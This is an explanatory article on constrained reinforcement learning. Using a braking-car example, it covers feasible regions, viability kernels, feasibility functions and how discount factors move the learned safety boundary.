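# Representing constraint-satisfying regions in constrained reinforcement learning

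## Constraints, policies and the states from which a policy stays safe

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards it receives. Constrained reinforcement learning adds rules that the program must obey while it collects reward. For instance, a warehouse robot must not run into people, and a car must not hit the vehicle ahead.

Some of these rules must hold at every future moment, not just now. A car can be several metres from a wall and already moving too fast to stop. Before handing control to a learned policy, we therefore need to know the states from which it will always keep the rule. The set of these states is the policy's feasible region. It is hard to find because the rule imposes a constraint at each of infinitely many future moments.

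### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, developed in operations research in the 1950s. At each time step, the system is in a state x, a list of numbers containing everything relevant to its future, and the controller chooses an action u. The state and action determine the next state or, in the general version, the probabilities of the possible next states. Earlier history has no further influence, which is what "Markov" refers to. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on feasible regions, uses the deterministic version, where a function f gives the next state as x′ = f(x, u).

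A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In the version without chance, a policy and a starting state x₀ fix the whole trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each step also yields a reward, a single number, and the usual aim is to make the discounted sum of rewards large:

V(x₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The policy's value function V gives the total discounted reward from each state onwards. It satisfies V(x) = r + γV(x′), where r is the immediate reward and x′ is the next state. Learning algorithms rely heavily on this relation because it involves only one step.

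The example used from here on is a braking car, which Yang and colleagues also use. The car drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Its state has two parts, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The action is an acceleration a between −10 and 0 m/s², so the car can brake or coast but cannot speed up. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds:

- new distance = d − 0.1v
- new speed = v + 0.1a

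Full braking thus reduces the speed by 1 m/s at every step. The reward is −a², which penalizes braking effort. Starting at 10 m/s with γ = 0.99, a policy that brakes at full strength until the car stops receives a reward of −100 on each of ten steps, for a value of about −956. Braking at half strength takes twenty steps with a reward of −25 each, for a value of about −455. A policy that never brakes has a value of 0, the highest possible, but drives into the obstacle. The reward alone cannot express what the designer wants, so the problem needs a constraint that rules out collisions.

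### A budget for the whole run or a rule for every step

The classical way to add constraints is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, described a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Reinforcement learning adopted this format but replaced the main cost with a reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) first lists a version in which every step incurs a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy is acceptable if its expected discounted total cost, averaged over starting states, stays within a budget.

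This version is popular partly because the total cost has the same form as the total reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum and treat the result as one ordinary reward. Budgets also suit quantities that add up, such as fuel or delay.

Limits on expected discounted cost are poorly suited to preventing collisions. If each violation costs 1 and γ = 0.99, a single crash 100 steps from now adds only 0.37 to the total, which is within a budget of 0.4. Because the total is averaged over runs, a policy can also meet the budget when a few runs are disastrous, as long as enough of the others are clean.

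The stricter alternative puts the constraint on each state. A constraint function h turns the rule into a number, with h(x) ≤ 0 exactly when the rule holds in state x, and the requirement is

h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, … without end.

For the car, h = −d, so the rule is that the distance never becomes negative. Many papers flip the sign so that positive values mean safety, so readers comparing formulas have to check the convention. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls constraints of this kind "state-wise" and treats them as hard limits at every step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) also uses the name but bounds the expected cost at each step, which is tighter than bounding a total but is still an average over runs.

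The budget is equivalent to the hard per-step rule when the cost is an indicator, equal to 1 when h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, and the budget is set to zero. The discounted total is then a sum of nonnegative terms, which is zero only if every term is zero. Since γᵗ is positive for every t, even a late violation makes the total positive. The total is therefore zero exactly when there is no violation at any step. Yang and colleagues use this equivalence to bring methods designed for budgets into their framework, and *FISAR* (2020) contains the same conversion for fixed-length runs without discounting. If outcomes are random, a zero expected total means that violations have probability zero.

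The argument requires nonnegative costs, an assumption that Wachi and colleagues also call important for their proofs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each safe step a small negative cost, so a threshold of zero on the undiscounted total still allows a chosen probability of violation.

Under a budget, whether it is acceptable to continue from a given state depends on how much cost the run has already incurred, so a safe region cannot be defined by the state alone. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports a related problem. With constraints on the expected frequencies of states and actions, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remaining decisions should be optimal from whatever state the system has reached. Constraints on each individual run do not have this problem. With a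 hard per-step rule, whether the rule can hold from now on depends only on the present state, so it makes sense to sort states into those that are safe to continue from and those that are not.

### Three sets, each inside the last

A function can define a set of points by the values it assigns to them. On a relief map, for example, every point has a height above or below sea level. The points at height zero form the shoreline, which is a level set of the height function. The points at height zero or below form the zero-sublevel set, which is the shoreline and everything under water. Checking whether a point is in this set requires only its height.

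The **constrained set** is the zero-sublevel set of h, which contains every state where the rule holds now, whatever happens afterwards. For the car, this means every state with d ≥ 0, at any speed.

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the other two sets, which depend on future states. The **feasible region of a policy** π is the set of all states from which following π keeps h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step. The **maximum feasible region** is the set of all states from which at least one policy keeps h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step.

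The feasible region of π lies inside the maximum feasible region, because if π satisfies the constraint forever from some state, then at least one policy does. The maximum feasible region lies inside the constrained set, because satisfying the constraint at every step includes satisfying it at step zero.

Both containments can be strict, as the car example shows. Under full braking from 10 m/s, the car covers 1.0 m in the first step, 0.9 m in the second, and so on down to 0.1 m, for a total of 5.5 m. Suppose it starts 4 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. It satisfies the constraint at that moment because the distance is positive. Under full braking, its distance at successive steps is 4.0, 3.0, 2.1, 1.3, 0.6, 0.0 and −0.5 m, so it violates the constraint at the sixth step, 0.6 seconds later. Gentler braking would not delay the violation. The state d = 4, v = 10 is therefore in the constrained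 set but outside the maximum feasible region.

The other gap appears with a policy that always brakes at half strength, which needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed, a car 8 m from the obstacle is in the maximum feasible region, because full braking would stop it in time, but it is outside the half-strength policy's feasible region because that policy brakes too weakly. The feasible region of a policy that never brakes contains only the states in which the car is already stationary.

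| Speed | Textbook formula v²/20 | Full braking in 0.1 s steps | Half braking in 0.1 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.25 m | 1.5 m | 2.75 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m | 5.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 20.0 m | 21.0 m | 41.0 m |

The textbook stopping distance, v²/20, applies when speed falls smoothly. In the stepped model, the car travels for each 0.1 seconds at the speed it had when the step began, so it always goes slightly further. At whole-number speeds the exact stopping distance is v²/20 + v/20. Yang and colleagues use v²/20 as the boundary of the maximum feasible region even though their simulated car moves in steps. At 10 m/s, this wrongly counts every state from 5.0 m up to just under 5.5 m as safe. For example, a car that starts at 5.2 m passes the obstacle line at the ninth step even under full braking.

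At the boundary, only full braking keeps the car safe. From d = 5.5 and v = 10, full braking leads to d = 4.5 and v = 9, and a car at 9 m/s needs exactly 4.5 m to stop. Half braking leads to d = 4.5 and v = 9.5, and a car at 9.5 m/s needs 5.0 m. A collision is then unavoidable, although it is still several steps away. At d = 6.5, one metre further back, the car could have coasted for one step and still stopped in time.

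The car is easy to check because it stands still after ten steps of full braking, and the infinitely many remaining constraints then hold automatically. A walking robot or an aircraft may never reach such a resting point, so a finite simulation cannot show in the same way that every future constraint holds. A feasibility function is useful here because its zero-sublevel set is a feasible region, so checking one number covers all future steps.

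### The idea's origin in viability theory

The maximum feasible region comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed for systems in economics, biology and engineering. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) considered large systems that had no goal to optimise and only had to remain "alive" by satisfying binding constraints. They modelled these systems with differential inclusions, which are like ordinary differential equations but allow a set of velocities at each state instead of just one. A controlled system fits this format because each available action gives one possible velocity.

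*The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) defines the viability kernel of a set as its largest closed subset that is viable under the system's dynamics, and reports that Aubin introduced the concept at a meeting in 1985. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990) describes the kernel as containing the initial conditions from which some solution stays in the set, and provides an algorithm to compute it. When the given set is the constrained set, the kernel is the maximum feasible region. Algorithms of this family ran on personal computers in the 1990s, but only for small dimensions (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995).

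*Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the kernel in reinforcement learning for the same reason as in the car example. Requiring a controller to avoid failure one step at a time is not enough, because the controller may reach a state that has not failed yet but from which it cannot avoid failing. From any state outside the kernel, every policy fails after a finite number of steps.

Later papers extend the definition to systems with random outcomes. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a state belongs to the kernel if the system can avoid failure at all times with probability one, and all other states are "unviable". *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of avoiding failure over a fixed number of steps. It also calls every state "safe" that is not itself a failure, so the car at 4 m and 10 m/s would be in a safe state even though failure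 is inevitable. Other authors reserve "safe" for states from which the system can continue to avoid failure. Because usage varies, the meaning of a claim about "safe states" depends on which set the paper is describing.

### Why the region and its size matter

A policy's feasible region is the set of states in which someone may switch it on and have the constraint hold for as long as it runs, provided the model is right. A policy started in any other state will eventually violate the constraint, even if it satisfies it for the first hundred steps. A learned policy is therefore incomplete without its region, and Yang and colleagues make the problem one of finding both.

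The region also has to be found again whenever the policy changes. In their braking experiments, Yang and colleagues trained neural-network policies and mapped the regions at intervals. After 10 training iterations, the regions were small and fast-moving cars crashed. After 10,000, the regions were close to the maximum. A map from early in training would have been far too small for the final policy, and relying on the final map at the start would have led to crashes.

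A region's size affects reward as well as safety. An optimal policy's region has to contain every trajectory that policy produces, so a controller confined to a smaller region may have to give up the best trajectories. Suppose the car were rewarded for speed. Within the maximum feasible region, it could hold 10 m/s until 5.5 m remained. If its designer confined it to the states from which half braking is enough, it would have to start slowing at 10.5 m, half a second earlier.

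A policy with a large feasible region does not necessarily earn a high reward. Full braking from the first moment has the largest possible region, but from 8 m at 10 m/s it earns −956 under the original reward. From the same state, a steady deceleration of 6⅔ m/s² stops the car in exactly 8 m and earns about −622. In *Feasible Policy Iteration*, Yang and colleagues therefore aim to find, among the policies with the maximum feasible region, the one with the highest value at every state in that region.

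## Replacing infinitely many constraints with one function

A feasibility function F replaces the infinitely many constraints h(xₜ) ≤ 0, one for each time step, with a single number for each state. Its usefulness depends on whether that number can be computed without following the trajectory forever.

### The definition

In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang and colleagues define the function for problems with finitely many states. F is a feasibility function of a policy π if it meets two conditions. First, F(x) ≤ 0 exactly when x is in the feasible region of π. Second, there is an operator R, meaning a rule that turns one function of the state into another, with these properties:

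- R leaves F unchanged, so RF = F. This is the self-consistency condition.
- R is monotone. If F₁ ≤ F₂ at every state, then RF₁ ≤ RF₂ at every state.
- R is a contraction. The largest gap between RF₁ and RF₂ at any state is at most γ times the largest gap between F₁ and F₂.

A function equal to 0 on the feasible region and 1 elsewhere meets the first condition, but writing it down requires already knowing the region. The operator provides a way to compute F. For the functions below, the value of RF at a state x depends only on x and on F at the next state x′, so each calculation covers one step and F(x′) accounts for the rest of the future.

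By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction leaves exactly one function unchanged, and applying it repeatedly from any starting function converges to that function. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 applications are enough to guarantee an error below 1% of its original size, while at γ = 0.99 guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459.

Monotonicity means that lowering the value at the next state never raises the value at the current state. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that the feasible region never shrinks when their algorithm updates the policy.

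In their later tutorial, Yang and colleagues use a looser definition that drops the operator. They also count barrier functions as feasibility functions. A barrier function describes a set that the controller can keep the system inside.

### Several constraints at one moment

Most systems have more than one rule. In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues simulated a small drone that had to follow a circle in a vertical plane, with limits on its height z, its tilt θ and its distance e from a moving reference point. They combined the limits into one constraint function:

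h = max{|z| − z_max, |θ| − θ_max, e − e_max}

The largest of several numbers is zero or less exactly when all of them are, so h ≤ 0 means the drone respects all three limits. This works for any finite list of constraints h₁, …, h_m. The list can include a budget if the state includes how much of it is left. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) does this by setting h to minus the remaining budget.

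The designer has to combine the constraints before computing the maximum feasible region. Suppose the braking car also had to keep a minimum speed of 5 m/s, so that h₂ = 5 − v. From 100 m away at 10 m/s, full braking would always satisfy the distance rule and coasting would always satisfy the speed rule, but no policy would always satisfy both. The state is therefore in the maximum feasible region for each rule but not in the one for the combined rule. With a fixed policy, the constraints can be combined before or after computing the region, because the policy's region for the combined rule is the overlap of its regions for the separate rules.

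Taking the maximum discards information about which constraint is closest to failing and how many have failed. A learner that lowers h by following its slope responds only to the worst constraint, because improving the second-worst does not lower h. The maximum also compares quantities in different units. Measuring tilt in degrees instead of radians makes the tilt term larger relative to the height term, which can change the value of h but never its sign.

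The combined function also treats a collision and a minor discomfort as equally forbidden. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps hard and soft constraints separate and prioritizes the hard ones.

### All future moments at once

The remaining step is to replace h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, … with the single inequality F(x) ≤ 0, where x is the current state. Yang and colleagues call this constraint aggregation and describe three functions that do it. The cost value function depends on the number and timing of violations, but not their size. The reachability function gives the size of the worst violation but not its timing. The constraint decay function depends only on the time of the first violation.

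Each function also has an optimal version F*, the infimum of its values over all policies at each state. If some policy attains this infimum, F*(x) ≤ 0 exactly when at least one policy satisfies the constraint forever from x, so the zero-sublevel set of F* is the maximum feasible region. Such a policy is guaranteed to exist when there are finitely many states and actions, but may not exist otherwise. For example, if an action can be any whole number n and a violation always follows n steps later, the value γⁿ can be made arbitrarily close to zero by increasing n, so F* = 0 even though every action leads to a violation.

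Aggregation over time still leaves one constraint for each state, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. They say that adding up the violations over all states as well, and penalising the sum with a single weight, usually produces a policy that is too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe in dangerous ones, because the same penalty applies everywhere.

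### The cost value function

Let c(x) be 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The cost value function is the discounted sum

F(x) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …, with x₀ = x.

As with a budget of zero, this total is never negative and is zero exactly when no step violates the constraint. Its zero-sublevel set is therefore the policy's feasible region.

Separating the first term from the others gives the self-consistency condition, and choosing the best action at each step gives the optimal equation:

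- fixed policy: F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′)
- optimal: F*(x) = c(x) + γ min over u of F*(x′), where x′ = f(x, u)

The fixed-policy equation has the same form as the one for the reward value V, with c in place of r. To check the contraction property, we substitute two functions F₁ and F₂ into the right-hand side and subtract. The costs cancel, leaving γ(F₁(x′) − F₂(x′)), which is at most γ times the largest gap between F₁ and F₂. This bound still holds with the minimum over actions, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most some amount in every position, their smallest entries differ by at most that amount.

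### The reachability function

The reachability function is the largest value of h along the trajectory:

F(x) = max over t of h(xₜ)

If the values of h approach a limit without ever reaching it, that limit takes the place of the maximum. Either way, F(x) ≤ 0 is equivalent to h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step, since a list of numbers has no positive entry exactly when its upper limit is zero or less. Yu and colleagues call F the safety value function and describe it as the worst constraint violation in the long term. Its equations are

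- fixed policy: F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)}
- optimal: F*(x) = max{h(x), min over u of F*(x′)}

Fisac and colleagues proposed the equation for the optimal policy in 2019, and Yu and colleagues extended it to any policy. The worst value from now on is the larger of the present value and the worst value from the next step on.

These equations are monotone, but they are not contractions, because nothing in them shrinks the gap between two functions. For a car parked 1 m from the obstacle, the next state is the same state and h = −1, so the equation becomes F = max{−1, F}. The correct value, −1, is a solution, but so is any larger number. A constant larger than every value of h even solves the fixed-policy equation at every state, and it would make the feasible region empty.

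The correct function is the smallest solution, and iterating from F = h finds it. After k iterations, the value at x is the largest h over the next k steps. In a finite problem, this value is exact after at most as many iterations as there are states, because by then every trajectory has begun to repeat. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, so it has no such guarantee.

Researchers therefore add a discount factor that makes the equation a contraction. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) does the same for the related problem of reaching a target while avoiding violations. The undiscounted function fits the tutorial's looser definition but not the one that requires a contraction.

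### The constraint decay function

Let N(x) be the number of steps before the first violation, with N(x) = 0 if the present state already violates the constraint and N(x) = ∞ if there is never a violation. The constraint decay function is

F(x) = γ^N(x), with γ^∞ = 0.

Any finite power of γ is positive, so F(x) ≤ 0 exactly when N(x) is infinite, which means x is in the feasible region. F(x) is 1 at a violation and falls towards 0 as the first violation gets further away. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) interprets F(x) as the urgency of the danger.

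For the one-step equation there are two cases. If x violates the constraint, F(x) = 1. If it does not, the first violation is one step further from x than from x′, so F(x) = γF(x′). Using c to switch between the cases gives

- fixed policy: F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x′)
- optimal: F*(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γ min over u of F*(x′)

The factor 1 − c(x) is the only difference from the cost value function. It removes everything that happens after the first violation. Because this factor is between 0 and 1, the equation is still monotone and a contraction.

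Yang, Zheng and Li prove the contraction property and the link to the maximum feasible region in a more general setting. Their function depends on both the state and the action, and their model allows several possible next states, with the worst one determining the value. If a state-action pair could lead to a state where every action has a positive value, a violation could follow within finitely many steps, so the pair's own value would not be zero. Pairs with value zero therefore lead only to states that offer another action with value zero, and the controller can keep choosing such actions forever.

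The two functions built on c bound each other. If the first violation happens at step N, the cost value is at least γ^N, the contribution of that violation alone, and at most γ^N/(1 − γ), the total if every later step is also a violation. One function is therefore zero exactly when the other is.

### Exact solutions for finite problems

With finitely many states, we can write F and c as columns of numbers with one entry per state. Let P be the square matrix whose row for each state contains a 1 in the column of the next state and 0 elsewhere. The equation for the cost value function becomes F = c + γPF, with the solution

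F = (I − γP)⁻¹c,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. For the constraint decay function, Yang and colleagues introduce a diagonal matrix C with entries 1 − c(x), which gives

F = (I − γCP)⁻¹c.

Suppose a car is 0.2 m from the obstacle, moving at 2 m/s and braking at full strength. It goes from state (0.2, 2) to (0.0, 1) and then to (−0.1, 0), where it stays. In a fourth state, the car is parked 1 m away. Only (−0.1, 0) violates the constraint. With γ = 0.9, the cost value F at that state satisfies F = 1 + 0.9F, so it is 10, and the values at (0.0, 1) and (0.2, 2) are 9 and 8.1. For the constraint decay function, C deletes the violating state's row from P, so that state's value is 1 and the values at (0.0, 1) and (0.2, 2) are 0.9 and 0.81. Both functions are 0 for the parked car. The reachability function has no such formula because taking a maximum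 is not linear.

Matrix solutions are practical only for small problems. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions already has a trillion states.

Applying R repeatedly uses less memory, but the apparent region before convergence depends on the starting function. If that function is zero everywhere, k rounds of either c-based equation detect only violations in the first k steps, counting the present one, so the apparent region is too large until the computation converges. If the function is 1 everywhere, every value stays positive after any finite number of rounds, because even a state that is safe forever has the value γᵏ after k rounds. Banach's theorem guarantees that the values converge to the correct ones, but nearly correct values can have the wrong sign, and in this case the zero-sublevel set is empty after every round.

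### The three functions for the braking car

Suppose the car starts 5.2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes at full strength. Its distances at successive steps are 5.2, 4.2, 3.3, 2.5, 1.8, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.0, −0.2 and −0.3 m. The first violation comes at step 9. The car stops at step 10, 0.3 m past the line, and remains there. (The model has no physical obstacle to stop it earlier.) With γ = 0.9:

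- The cost value is 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁰ + … = 0.9⁹/0.1, or about 3.87.
- The reachability value is 0.3, because the car ends up 0.3 m past the line.
- The constraint decay value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387.

If the car starts at 6 m, it stops with 0.5 m to spare, and the values are 0, −0.5 and 0. The table gives the values for this and other starting distances, all at 10 m/s with full braking.

| Starting distance | First violation | Cost value | Reachability | Constraint decay |
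|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | step 6 | 5.31 | 1.5 | 0.531 |
| 5.2 m | step 9 | 3.87 | 0.3 | 0.387 |
| 5.4 m | step 10 | 3.49 | 0.1 | 0.349 |
| 5.5 m | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.0 m | never | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 20.0 m | never | 0 | −14.5 | 0 |

The cost value is exactly ten times the constraint decay value in every row because the car never returns from the wrong side of the line. If it could return after one step, the two values would be equal.

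At whole-number speeds, the reachability function under full braking is −d + v²/20 + v/20. Yang and colleagues use the textbook stopping distance, so their formula lacks the v/20 term and gives −0.2 instead of 0.3 when d is 5.2 m and v is 10 m/s.

All three values depend on the policy. If the vehicle starts 8 m before the line at 10 m/s, full braking gives 0, −2.5 and 0. With half braking, it crosses the line at step 11 and stops 2.5 m beyond it, giving 3.14, 2.5 and 0.314.

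### Why the region is the same

In every row of the table, the three functions are either all positive or all at most zero, because for each function F, F(x) ≤ 0 exactly when h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t. The functions assign different amounts to a violation.

The designer can therefore choose the form of a feasibility function F. Multiplying F by a positive number or replacing it with max{F, 0} leaves its zero-sublevel set unchanged. Yang and colleagues use the second change to assume, without loss of generality, that F is never negative. They note that only the set of feasible states matters, not the values of F within it, and that the optimal policy inside the region does not depend on the choice of function.

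This equivalence holds for exact functions, but a learner has only estimates. The three functions differ in how easy they are to estimate and in how estimation errors change the boundary.

### What each function offers a learner

Inside the region, the reachability function gives a margin, which is −0.5 for the car at 6 m and −14.5 at 20 m, while the other two functions give 0 for both. The reachability value passes smoothly through zero at a starting distance of 5.5 m, so an error of 0.05 in the estimate moves the boundary by 0.05 m. The constraint decay value jumps from 0.349 to 0 at the same point. For a car starting at 5.2 m, the exact distance at step 8 is zero, so a tiny negative rounding error would make step 8 the first violation and raise the constraint decay value from 0.387 to 0.430, but would barely change the reachability value.

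Because the reachability value reflects the margin, a learner that minimises it seeks the largest margin even when a smaller one would be safe. From 20 m, achieving the optimal value of −14.5 requires full braking at once, since coasting for a single step reduces the final gap to 13.5 m. Yu and colleagues object that such a policy always pursues the lowest possible value and ignores the task, although the safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the region. The two c-based functions assign the same value to all actions that keep the car safe for ever.

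Outside the region, the reachability function gives the size of the worst violation, which is useful when h is a continuous quantity such as distance. Yang and colleagues consider it better suited than the cost value function to drawing accurate regions in such tasks. Ganai and colleagues criticise it as a training signal, however, because it depends only on the worst violation. Suppose a robot breaches its minimum distance from a wall by 0.1 m five times and then by 0.3 m once. Changing the policy to remove the five smaller violations leaves the value at 0.3 for every state before the large one. A policy that minimises the worst violation may also accumulate any number of smaller ones.

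Ganai and colleagues instead use a discounted sum of violation sizes, which reflects both how large the violations are and how often they occur. The sum is still zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever. For the car at 5.2 m, with the distance past the line as the cost, it is about 1.12. The constraint decay function keeps less information than either, since it gives the same value to a policy that recovers after one violation and to one that never recovers.

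The cost value and constraint decay functions need only a yes-or-no label for each state. *Recovery RL* (2020), whose algorithm switches to a backup policy when danger is near, uses only these labels because they are easier to provide than carefully sized costs. For example, a camera-guided robot arm may be able to detect that it has touched an obstacle without any measure of how close it was beforehand.

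These functions differ in the range of values they can take. The reachability function has the same units and range as h. The cost value function can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, while the constraint decay function stays between 0 and 1. The 0-to-1 limit helps because the training target for F(x) contains the network's own estimate of F(x′), so errors can compound. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a comparison of methods for autonomous driving, keeps the factor 1 − c even though its simulated drives continue after a violation, on the grounds that the factor limits the estimate from above and prevents over-estimation. Yang and colleagues enforce the limit with a sigmoid output function, which produces only values between 0 and 1, and train the network with the cross-entropy loss common in classification.

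A sigmoid never produces exactly zero, so they accept a state as feasible if its value is below 0.1. With that threshold, their policies had no violations on four classic control tasks. The threshold is sound if a system that avoids violations for a certain number of steps, which depends on γ, can avoid them forever. Even a perfect estimate would admit any state whose first violation is at least 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 230 steps away at γ = 0.99. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 32.5 m to stop. If it has only 32.4 m, full braking delays the first violation until step 25. At γ = 0.9 the state's value is then 0.072, so it is wrongly accepted as feasible.

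**Learning without a model.** All three fixed-policy equations can be used with recorded transitions, without knowing the function f. The learner takes one observed step from x to x′, evaluates the right-hand side with its current estimate of F(x′), and moves F(x) a little towards the result. These updates converge because the equations are contractions, but for the reachability function this is true only of the discounted form.

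The optimal equations are harder to use in this way because the minimum over u depends on the next states of actions the system did not take. A function G(x, u) solves this problem by giving the value of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards, so the learner can compare actions by comparing outputs of G. *Recovery RL* trains such a function on recorded transitions that include deliberate violations, some collected by steering a simulated agent into the nearest obstacle.

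Environments in reinforcement learning may have random outcomes. The constraint decay equation carries over if we replace F(x′) with its expected value, because the equation is linear in F(x′). F is then the expected value of γ^N, which at γ = 1 is the probability of ever violating the constraint. The reachability equation does not carry over directly, as Ganai and colleagues note. The expected value of a maximum is generally larger than the maximum of the expected values, so averaging over next states inside the equation does not give the expected worst violation.

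## How discounting moves the boundary

Researchers add a discount factor to the reachability equation because learning algorithms have trouble without one. Where they place the factor can change which states count as safe.

### Too many solutions without discounting

The undiscounted equation, F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)}, has many solutions, and a learner can get stuck on a wrong one. If a network starts with the value 5 for the car parked 1 m from the obstacle, its training target is max{−1, 5} = 5. The error is zero, so training never corrects the value, however often the learner observes the parked car.

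Every wrong solution is too conservative. Any solution has F(x) ≥ h(x) and F(x) ≥ F(x′), so F(x) is at least as large as every future value of h. The zero-sublevel set of a wrong solution therefore contains only feasible states, but it may leave out most of the feasible region.

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that engineers cannot speed up a calculation by starting from the solution to a similar problem, because the iteration has to start from h. Suppose the obstacle moves 1 m further away and we start from the old solution. A car parked 3 m from the new position has the old value −2, and max{−3, −2} is −2 at every iteration. All values stay 1 m too high, so a car at 10 m/s needs 6.5 m to count as safe instead of 5.5 m. If the obstacle had moved closer, the old values would have been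 too low, and taking the maximum would have raised them to the correct values.

The extra solutions correspond to other tasks. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) showed that every sufficiently regular solution of the continuous-time equation over a finite horizon is the value function of some task with its own condition on the final state. In the moved-obstacle example, the old function acts as such a condition because it requires the car to finish at least 1 m short.

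### Learning only "safe" or "unsafe"

One way to avoid discounting is to give up the margin. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, used a function G(x, u) that is 1 if taking action u in state x makes a violation unavoidable and 0 otherwise. It satisfies

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) min over u′ of G(x′, u′),

where c(x) is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This is the optimal constraint decay equation, written for state-action pairs, with γ = 1. It is not a contraction and can have infinitely many solutions.

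Castellano and colleagues worked out what those solutions look like when transitions are deterministic and there are finitely many actions. One solution is useless because it equals 1 everywhere and so declares every state unsafe. For any other solution, let C be the set of states that have at least one action with G = 0. They proved that:

- the system can stay in C forever without violating the constraint
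- any policy that avoids actions with G = 1 keeps it there
- no state outside C can reach C under any policy.

They call C "maximal" because of the last property, but C can be much smaller than the maximum feasible region. For the braking car, we can pick any distance D and label a state safe if the car can stop at least D metres short of the obstacle. A car outside this set cannot enter it, because a car that could enter could then stop D metres short, and so would already be inside. Every choice of D therefore gives a solution, including D = 50, for which a car parked 49 m from the obstacle is labelled unsafe.

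Known safe examples rule out some of these solutions. If the designer labels a car parked at 1 m as safe, D can be at most 1. Castellano and colleagues train a neural classifier on a fixed set of such examples and on recorded transitions that the current classifier labels unsafe. They train it until it predicts every label correctly, recompute the labels, and repeat until the new labels match its predictions. They found that the safe examples helped stop the classifier from labeling everything unsafe.

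The test compared the binary method with a discounted reachability learner (γ = 0.9999) on a simulated pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, with five possible torques. Over five training runs, the binary method had fewer failures. After training, a policy that chose at random among the actions the binary method labelled safe avoided failure in all or nearly all episodes. The discounted learner matched this only when it required a large extra margin, which left fewer actions to choose from. The pendulum has only two state variables, angle and speed, so the test does not show whether the binary method works on larger systems.

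### Discounting towards the present margin

Fisac and colleagues proposed the most widely used remedy in 2019. With the sign convention used here, their equation for a fixed policy is

F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F(x′)}.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth, Fisac and colleagues (2026) interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends now and only the current value of h counts. They prove that a version with disturbances and random transitions is a contraction for any fixed policy. With discounting, the parked car's equation has only one solution, −1, and a learner can start from any function.

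The drawback of discounting is a bias towards classifying states as safe. Let M(x) be the true largest value of h along the trajectory from x. Substituting M into the right-hand side gives (1 − γ)h(x) + γM(x), which is at most M(x) because h(x) ≤ M(x). The right-hand side is monotone, so applying it repeatedly can only lower the values, which converge to F. Therefore F ≤ M everywhere, so the zero-sublevel set of F contains the whole feasible region but can also contain states from which the policy will violate the constraint.

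Suppose h is −1 now and 0.1 at every later step. The true maximum is 0.1, so the state is infeasible. The next state has F = 0.1, which gives

- at γ = 0.9: F = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01, so the state counts as safe
- at γ = 0.99: F = 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.089, so it counts as unsafe.

A comfortable margin now can thus cancel a guaranteed violation one step later. If h stays at −1 for N steps before rising to 0.1, the value is −1 + 1.1γ^N. For N = 100, this is positive only if γ is above 0.99905.

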